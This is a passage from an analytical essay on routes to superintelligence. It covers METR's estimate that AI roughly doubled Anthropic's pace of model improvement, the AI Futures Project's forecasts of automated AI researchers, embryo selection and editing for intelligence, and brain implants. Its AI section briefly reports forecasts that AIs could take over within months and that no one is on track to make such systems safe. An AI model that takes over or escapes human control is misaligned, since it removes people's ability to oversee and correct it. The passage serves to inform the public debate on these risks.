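A small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The scores covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR's staff worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try those models.

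Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies only to "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and results that a computer can grade.

The main published evidence of a speed-up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got estimates ranging from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9 when it varied the assumed distribution of question difficulty, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

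Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding the unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that these models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. One could still argue this from the public models alone.

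Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that it redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), so it had a financial interest in how the results looked. But METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models and kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. The estimate is more credible than a company's statement about itself, but less credible than a result that other researchers could reproduce.

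### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Companies can also make faster progress by buying more chips or hiring more people. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

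In the interviews, one researcher said that colleagues used to leave some ideas untested because programming each experiment took a day or two, and that they now try far more of them. Humans still choose the ideas but can test them much faster. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described "signs of life".

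Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR agreed in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

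The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because employees of the leading companies had been describing something similar for months.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much more productive they would need to be, using three steps that each rest on a separate assumption. She now works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

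**Software has to make up for hardware.** Cotra treats an AI's capability as the product of its training compute and the quality of its algorithms, so their growth rates add up. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to more than double their pace to double the total. With c as the growth rate of training compute and s as the old growth rate of algorithm quality,

required speed-up in algorithms = (2(c + s) − c) / s = 2 + c/s

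This is 3 if compute and algorithms used to grow equally fast, and 2.5 if compute grew half as fast as algorithms. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

**Researchers need computing for experiments.** She assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, using a standard formula from economics:

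pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing for experiments)

If the computing grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Companies used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips, but hiring has continued at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more extra labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months at this pace, the gain needed from AI may be around tenfold.

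She compares a tenfold gain in this sense to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times the staff, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

The second assumption has the largest effect on the answer. If labour has a weight of one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's division of OpenAI's research budget, instead of one-half, the required gain is the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If the weight is two-thirds, the required gain is only about 3 to 5 times. Tenfold is a reasonable central figure, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

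Anthropic's staff gave a similar estimate in October, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but it is weak confirmation because the figure comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

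Cotra calculates that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027. This assumes that neither a shortage of computing power nor the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cancels the next round of gains, and that AI becomes useful for the parts of research that people still do.

The result depends heavily on how strongly the acceleration compounds. If the pace starts at twice the old rate and doubles again with every two years' worth of old-rate progress, it becomes infinite after about 17 months. This takes about nine months if each doubling requires one year's worth of progress, and almost three years if each requires four. Anthropic has made roughly two years' worth of progress since October 2025 while its pace about doubled, which favours the two-year case, but this is a single doubling and part of it had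 other causes.

### The AI Futures Project's dates before November

The AI Futures Project has published more dated forecasts of this process than anyone else, and it uses three milestones:

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI |
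| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work |

The project became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later because they thought the event could come many years after 2027 but only a couple of years before it.

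Their dates then moved later, and later still moved back:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, as the most likely year |
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 (his median) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April, with a 50% chance of SAR before 2029 (his estimate) |
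| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027, and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

The December forecast came from a new mathematical model with three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Once it has both abilities, it can take over AI research, and the intelligence explosion begins. The model dated the first stage by using METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computing an Automated Coder would need.

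Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* for the earlier dates in April. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also revised his opinion of what an Automated Coder would need to handle with 80% success, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. At four months per doubling, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months.

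That threshold was a weakness of the method. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred a new method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1. By this measure, increases in uplift from 1.5 to 2 and from 2 to 3 each count as one doubling. The new method hardly changed their dates.

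In February, the project also compared the original scenario with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures of AI progress were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

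### The November methods

The project treated METR's report as its most important new evidence. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Counting 80% of the extra pace in METR's index estimate gives about the same number (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). They then dated SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertain parameters |
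| Extend staff estimates of their own speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed, trusting the staff estimates | December 2027 |
| The same, assuming that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier | July 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple feedback model, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
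| The project's own model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates in the first five rows don't account for any further acceleration from automation, so Lifland and colleagues think they may be too late. The staff estimates could make the date too early if people exaggerate how much AI helps them. Benjamin Todd also extended the task-automation data and got a similar result, with Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research perhaps close to fully automated by the end of the year.

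The seven rows mostly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent measurements. Nearly all of them depend on about a year of data from one company, and several use the same staff estimates or the same result from METR. If Anthropic's pace has risen by less than METR believes, most of these dates are too early for the same reason.

The February date in the last row is the least convincing. The project's model simulates many futures by drawing its uncertain parameters at random, and the forecasters kept only those that matched METR's estimate. In the typical future they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important work on its own. Lifland and colleagues got a later date when they also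 required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because slower growth at that point fits better with slower growth afterwards.

### Why the August model gave this less than 4%

Less than three months before the November update, the project's model assigned low odds to the speed-up METR reported. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the team's most aggressive, it gave a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

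The three-stage structure probably explains part of the error. The August forecast put AC, the end of the first stage, well in the future, and the largest gains were to come once AI could replace programmers and then choose experiments. Assistants for human programmers were expected to have a smaller effect. In Cotra's formula, even tripling research labour multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by only about 1.7, and that of overall progress by less, because training compute doesn't speed up with it.

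So if METR is right, either AI helps programmers far more than the model allowed before it can replace them, or it is already improving other parts of research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) leaves both possibilities open. Lifland and colleagues examined changes to the parameters and to the model itself but could not reach strong conclusions.

The project's two comparisons with *AI 2027* suggest that AI at a given level of ability is more useful for research than the scenario assumed. In July, AI's measured progress was at about 75% of the scenario's pace. Yet by November, AI was speeding up research by as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

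This is another reason to doubt the filtered date of February 2027. The filter kept only the few runs that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up under the old assumptions. If the real cause of the speed-up is something the model leaves out, those runs match November 2026 by luck and are a poor guide to what happens next. The simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, although they don't explain the speed-up either.

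### Was it a delayed gain from reasoning models?

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and estimates a 90% acceleration. Nostalgebraist finds that this was mainly an acceleration by OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. On this account, each company sped up about twofold, once. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's acceleration, because they weren't good enough at the time.

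This fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers and METR's own view that other factors played a large part in late 2025. METR still attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but much of its evidence for that is redacted, so outsiders can't tell how well it counters nostalgebraist's argument. If Anthropic got a delayed gain from a new training method, its progress in 2027 should continue at about the present pace, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up research, the pace should keep rising, and other companies with similar AI should see the same effect.

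METR's study from early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues tried to repeat it with newer tools (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026), but many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. The sample therefore probably left out the people who gain the most from AI, which would make the measured benefit too small. The researchers also couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. So the 2025 result is poor evidence about late 2026, and no good experiment has replaced it.

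Even if METR is right about the cause, a twofold speed-up doesn't guarantee an explosion. Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. He thinks the result rules out the most pessimistic views about scarce computing, since progress doubled without being held back by it, but he had always thought the shortage was more likely to matter somewhat later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, though Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too. Whether progress accelerates after automation affects the project's forecast for TED-AI more than its forecast for SAR, because going from SAR to TED-AI within 2027 requires strong feedback.

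### Other forecasters, and the condition on every date

Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. Small errors in the measured acceleration lead to large errors in the forecast date, and the measurements so far are noisy. His lower odds seem easier to defend than the project's, given how much the 2027 dates depend on a single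 company's data.

The project's 2027 forecasts also assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues want companies to slow it, first through an industry-wide pause and then through an international agreement, because they don't think anyone is on track to make a SAR safe. In September, during METR's assessment, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. If companies slow down, SAR could arrive well after 2027 even if the project has judged the technology correctly.

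## Raising human intelligence through genetics

The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that machines will take over research from people. Vinge's fourth route, biology, would instead make people better at research. Parents would use genetics to have more intelligent children. Some of those children would become researchers, and the most able would improve the genetic techniques, as in Good's feedback loop but with humans in place of machines.

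Parents in the United States can already pay for embryo selection, in which they choose the most promising of several embryos. Editing an embryo's DNA could in principle raise intelligence further. The most ambitious proposal is to breed several generations of embryos in a laboratory, using eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, before any child is born.

### The best of ten embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and usually transfer one embryo at a time to the womb. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read its DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of a great many genetic variants. If the parents choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence, the average gain over a random choice is

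expected gain = E(n) × s

E(n) is how far the best of n embryos typically lies above their average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each extra embryo soon adds little. The other term, s, is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings.

The best-known estimate comes from Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*. Carl Shulman is the critic who questioned Legg's confidence about AGI, and Nick Bostrom is a philosopher. They set s at 7.5 points, according to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), which gives for ten embryos

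1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points

The post calls 7.5 a conservative figure, because the IQs of brothers and sisters have a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points. But s describes the predictions, and a weak predictor gives all the embryos similar scores however much the children would really differ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, and the genetic variance among siblings is about half that of the population, so

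s = 15 × √½ × r ≈ 10.6 × r

where r is the strength of the prediction when researchers compare siblings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its square is roughly the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. To get 7.5 points, r has to be 0.71, which means a score that explains half of all variation in IQ. Shulman and Bostrom's figure was therefore cautious about how much siblings differ but very optimistic about prediction.

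### What current predictors can do

Researchers usually test a polygenic score on unrelated people, which can make it look more useful for choosing embryos than it is. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that a score may partly identify well-off families whose children do well for social reasons, which doesn't help in choosing between two embryos with the same parents.

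*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, a 2025 study of British twins, compared how well polygenic scores predict traits among unrelated people and between siblings. In early adulthood, the score predicted general cognitive ability with a strength of 0.30 among unrelated people but only 0.15 between fraternal twins, who are as genetically similar as ordinary siblings. Prediction of height kept 87% of its strength between fraternal twins.

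The critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses figures from a large study of siblings. By these figures, existing polygenic scores explain 4.9% of the variation in IQ, and no such score could explain more than 14%.

The company Nucleus Genomics reports a much better predictor. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's September 2026 model explained about 19% of the variation in a test on some 40,000 siblings. Nucleus expects the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos to differ by 14.3 IQ points. Choosing the top embryo instead of an average one would gain only half of that, or 7.2 points.

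The table applies the formula to each of these figures.

| Source of the predictor's strength | r | s (IQ points) | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 0.71 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Nucleus's model, 2026 | 0.44 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| The critical essay's ceiling | 0.37 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| The critical essay's existing score | 0.22 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| British twins | 0.15 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

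The twin figure is imprecise because only about 1,060 pairs took the ability tests. Its margin of error runs from a gain of 1 point to a gain of 4. The score used was also based on a 2018 genetic study, so a newer score may well do better.

Nucleus's figure is harder to assess because it is above the essay's supposed ceiling. The ceiling could be too low, because researchers estimated it from brief intelligence tests, whose noise hides part of the genetic effect. But Nucleus also has an interest in a high number, and nobody has yet followed children whose parents chose them this way. On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which polices advertising for American industry, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It concluded that the company had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

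All these figures also assume ten healthy embryos, any of which would become a child if transferred. Real patients often have about five, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients. A theoretical gain of about 3 points fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. The same proportional losses would reduce Nucleus's 7.2 points to between 1 and 2.

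### Other traits and the environment

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait (pleiotropy), so a couple who select for intelligence might unknowingly raise the risk of some illness. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues that variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with less disease, and that parents can guard against bad combinations by using a score that covers several traits. This is a reasonable answer for small gains, though a combined score can only include side effects researchers have already found.

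The environment limits what parents can expect for any one child. According to the critical essay, when the same person takes an IQ test twice within 30 days, the two scores differ by 8 points on average, more than the expected gain from selection. This matters a great deal to a couple paying for a brighter child, but not much for a forecast about millions of children, because luck averages out.

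The essay also describes a stranger result in British data, where variants associated with higher IQ in the people who carried them tended to be associated with lower IQ in people whose parents carried them but didn't pass them on. If these variants really do lower children's IQ through their parents, some of the gain would disappear a generation later. An unknown bias in the studies is a more likely explanation, according to the essay, but that would also be worrying because companies build their scores from similar data.

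Using genetic scores on embryos adds uncertainty, because almost all the evidence comes from people already alive. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast-cancer scores, found mostly modest differences between embryos and did not support using the scores on their own in everyday care. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use and that choosing embryos for intelligence or height falls outside reproductive medicine.

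### Editing an embryo

Editing doesn't depend on how many embryos a couple has. A doctor could add a useful variant that neither parent carries, and there is no obvious limit to the total gain. Current work has the much simpler aim of repairing disease-causing genes. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that Origin Genomics, a New York company, hopes to show that the benefits of such repairs in embryos outweigh the risks.

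Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, whereas a disease like sickle-cell anaemia comes from a mutation in a single gene. If a typical useful edit added 0.2 IQ points, matching Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points would take nearly 60 successful edits, and each edit risks damaging the DNA elsewhere.

Gene editing also requires knowing which variants cause the effect. People inherit neighbouring pieces of DNA together, so a score can predict well by counting a variant that has no effect itself but is near one that does. Embryo selection still works in that case because the chosen embryo usually has both variants, but editing only the one with no effect would not change the trait.

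The law is also an obstacle to editing embryos. In 2015 the US Congress used the annual budget law to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and it has renewed the ban repeatedly. Britain and many other countries prohibit such pregnancies outright. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. These rules don't apply to embryo selection, which leaves the DNA unchanged.

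### Several generations in a laboratory

Simply making more embryos would not get very far. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by an advocate of enhancement, expects about 6 points from ten embryos, 10.5 from a hundred and only 11.5 from two hundred, and concludes that "we need a better technique". One candidate is iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in its current form in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. It has four steps:

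1. Scientists read the DNA of many embryos and choose those with the highest scores.
2. They take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, ideally within six months.
3. They combine these eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. They repeat the process until the gains are large enough, and only then start a pregnancy.

Ten cycles of six months each take five years. If each cycle added 11.5 points, the average child's IQ would rise by 115 points, to 215. On the bell curve that defines IQ, about one person in 100 trillion would score that high, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived. Even Nucleus's 7.2 points per cycle would give an average IQ of 172, which about one person in a million reaches.

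Nobody can check such numbers against real people. An IQ score measures how someone compares with others, so 215 has no clear meaning if there is nobody to compare with. The twin study found that its genetic score predicted equally well at the high and low ends, but only within an ordinary sample of a few thousand people. Nobody knows whether effects that add up within that range would still add up in a child with far more favourable variants than anyone has ever had.

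The gain per cycle would also shrink. As the selected embryos come to share the same high-scoring variants, they differ less, and s falls. The score also becomes less accurate, because it relies partly on variants that have no effect themselves but sit near ones that do, and each cycle reshuffles the DNA and separates some of them. Adding the same gain for every cycle therefore overstates the total, even if nothing goes wrong biologically.

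Selective breeding can clearly change some traits by several standard deviations. Breeders have pushed growth in chickens far beyond the original range, and advocates can point to this as a precedent. But fast-growing chickens often have leg and heart problems, and breeders discard the birds that turn out badly, which parents could not accept for their children.

Laboratories can't yet complete even one cycle with human cells. In 2016 Japanese researchers turned mouse skin cells into eggs that produced healthy, fertile mice. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026), a June announcement, reports that the company's scientists made early human eggs from blood cells by growing miniature ovaries, but have not yet matured them. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* describes a similar stage for sperm at the University of Pennsylvania, where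 some human cells began the cell division that produces sperm but did not finish developing. There have been stronger claims about human sperm, and Delange's *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (2026) examines the scientific and safety problems that remain.

### Waiting for the children

A date for this route is the sum of three numbers:

date of effect = year the technique is ready + years until enough parents use it + 20 to 25 years of growing up

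The last number is generous. A gifted person might start useful research at 20 to 25, but many scientists don't finish their training until nearly 30. The table also includes a year for fertility treatment and pregnancy.

| Starting point | Delay before wide use | Children born | Children start research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection as Nucleus has sold it since June 2025 | None | 2026 | 2046–2051 |
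| A stronger technique, ready in 2030 | None | 2031 | 2051–2056 |
| The same technique | 10 years | 2041 | 2061–2066 |
| Working human eggs and sperm in 2035, then ten cycles of selection | 10 years | 2051 | 2071–2076 |

A breakthrough in 2030 would therefore not affect research until after 2050, even if parents used it immediately. The last row is only an illustration, because no known trend predicts when lab-grown eggs and sperm will work.

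Take-up of embryo selection may be slow even if people like the idea. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports that 61% of people in a study were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. But screening requires IVF, which is expensive and unpleasant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the share of Americans who would ever go through it for this purpose at probably no more than about 10%. Lab-grown eggs could change that, because women would need a blood test instead of hormone injections and surgery.

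If 10% of children came from selected embryos and gained 7.2 points on average, the share of those children with an IQ above 145 would be about four times the usual share, and the number of such people in the whole population would rise by a third. With the twin study's 2.4 points, that number would rise by only 7%. Either increase would be good for science, but neither looks like the start of a singularity. Shulman and Bostrom similarly expected selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the 50 years to 2064. They thought lab-grown eggs and sperm could make the changes very large.

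Other advocates have mostly predicted when the technology will arrive rather than when it will have effects. According to the 2016 blog post on Shulman and Bostrom's work, researchers would find the relevant genes within five to ten years, allowing accurate prediction of IQ. That period has ended, and the best reported predictor explains 19% of the variation. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, based on the science of 2016 and 2017, estimated that selection among hundreds of lab-grown embryos was more than five years away and iterated selection more than ten. These were minimum waits, so the fact that the technology doesn't exist yet doesn't refute them. The analysis also warned that iterated selection might take decades and that the first embryos might cost $1 million to $100 million.

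Testing the results is slow too. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found that these scores predict almost no differences in cognitive ability in infancy and are most accurate at about age 25. Scientists could run ten cycles of selection in five years, but they would then have to wait two decades or more to learn whether the resulting adults were as intelligent as predicted.

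This delay also weakens the feedback. Ord's argument requires the rounds to keep getting shorter for a singularity to occur, but they can't, because no genetic technique shortens childhood. If the first enhanced researchers start work in 2051 and improve the method immediately, the children who benefit will start their own research in 2072 at the earliest. A brain implant that worked in adults would avoid that wait.

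## Brain–computer interfaces and brain emulation

An adult with a brain implant could start using it within months. Whole brain emulation, software that reproduces a particular brain's function from a detailed scan, wouldn't require waiting for a new generation either. An emulated scientist would start with the original's training, and its owners could make as many copies as their computers allowed. Bostrom counts both technologies among the routes to superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to his book.

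Brain implants already help patients, but so far only by restoring abilities lost to illness or injury. Brain emulation would change far more, but nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm's nervous system.

### What implants read and write

When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes slightly, and a nearby electrode can detect the change. A computer learns which patterns of firing accompany a person's attempts to move or speak, and turns those patterns into cursor movements or words.

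For years, most long-term human studies used the Utah array, a grid of 96 stiff silicon electrodes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the array often distinguishes well under 150 neurons. The N1 implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts. The first three users, all paralysed, controlled a cursor at up to 8.0 bits per second. Some threads slipped back in one user after surgery, and Neuralink had to adjust its software to compensate.

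Implants can also send signals into the nervous system. A cochlear implant restores some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve through about twenty electrodes, and deep brain stimulation reduces the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Implants write to the brain much less precisely than they read from it, because these currents affect many neurons at once. In animals, researchers can control single neurons with light after altering the cells' genes, but Zanichelli and colleagues don't consider this viable in people at present.

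### Speech at half the normal speed

The best results in humans in 2026 are in speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with the paralysing disease ALS who has used an implant at home for two years without researchers present and works full time. His implant has 256 electrodes, and in 2024 his doctors put his conversational speed at about 32 words per minute.

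Paradromics, whose implant has 421 electrodes, announced in September that its first user had chosen her own words in real time and spoken to her grandchildren by phone. In October Neuralink reported a faster result, with one participant reaching 75 words per minute in the first week and about one word in 17 wrong (凤凰网, *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破*, 2026). Neuralink did not say what kind of test this was or whether the speed has lasted.

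These speeds can be converted into bits using Claude Shannon's estimate that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, or about six per word. Neuralink's 75 words per minute is about 7.5 bits per second, close to its cursor record. Ordinary conversation, at about 150 words per minute, carries about 15 bits per second.

Communicating at half the normal speed is a large gain for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person would be having brain surgery to communicate more slowly and with more mistakes. Paradromics says it wants to "restore and enhance" human capabilities, but none of these results exceeds normal human ability, and the trials aren't designed to test for enhancement. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people who have lost the ability to communicate, and its main measure is how many suffer harm from the device or the surgery within a year.

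### Kurzweil's connection to the cloud

Kurzweil expects people to start connecting their brains to the cloud in the 2030s. Nanoscale devices would enter the brain through its capillaries and link the neocortex, the outer layer that handles language and abstract thought, to artificial neurons in data centres. People would think with both, much as they now think with different parts of one brain.

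People who can type with an implant can already send questions to a chatbot, which is a weak form of the connection. Kurzweil means a much closer one, which would probably require exchanging signals with a large number of neurons. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons. If one electrode per thousand neurons were enough, the interface would need 16 million electrodes, about 14 doublings from Neuralink's 1,024.

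A paralysed man received a 96-electrode Utah array in 2004, and the first Neuralink user received 1,024 electrodes in 2024, or about one doubling every six years. At that pace, 14 doublings would take more than 80 years. Finishing by the end of 2039 would require doubling the number about every 11 months. In June 2025, Neuralink was aiming for an even faster pace, with more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028, which would mean doubling about every eight months. It has not yet shown that people can live safely with that many.

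If the history of electrodes is irrelevant to Kurzweil's forecast because his devices wouldn't need surgery, then the successful trials aren't evidence for his date either. Nobody has tested anything like his devices in a person, and a forecast for the 2030s leaves little time to invent them, prove them safe and persuade healthy people to use them.

### Would a faster connection make people smarter?

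Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that healthy people have little to gain from a brain–computer interface. They can already get information from the internet through their eyes, and the retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second. Someone reading 250 words per minute takes in only about 25 bits of language per second, so reading speed is limited by how fast the brain can make sense of the words rather than by the eye, and a faster connection wouldn't change that.

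To think faster, a person would also need to upgrade the parts of the brain that interpret the data, and those parts make up most of the brain. Bostrom pointed out that a device able to do that work would itself be an artificial general intelligence, and that anyone who had one would not need the surgery.

Advocates of enhancement mostly answer that the problem is output. Musk has long complained that people take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly through their thumbs, and he hopes a direct link would help humans keep up with AI. Words also compress thoughts, so a link that transmitted thoughts directly might convey more. Bostrom allowed that the brain might gradually learn to use an implant, as a baby learns to interpret signals from its eyes.

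Someone directing a team of AI agents might indeed get more done with an output of 100 bits per second than with 15. But the machines would still do most of the thinking, so the date of any singularity would still depend on them. Sharing thoughts directly is harder, because each brain stores ideas in its own way and a computer would have to translate between them.

The slowest step is therefore sending information into the brain in a form it can use. Speech implants do little to address this because they only read brain signals, and there is no trend in writing to the brain on which to base a forecast date.

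### Copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguished a simulation, which produces the same behaviour as the original, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the internal processes that cause the behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

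*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a project that plans to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data. The project may be closer to a simulation, and questions remain about its usefulness and feasibility.

Making an emulation would take three steps:

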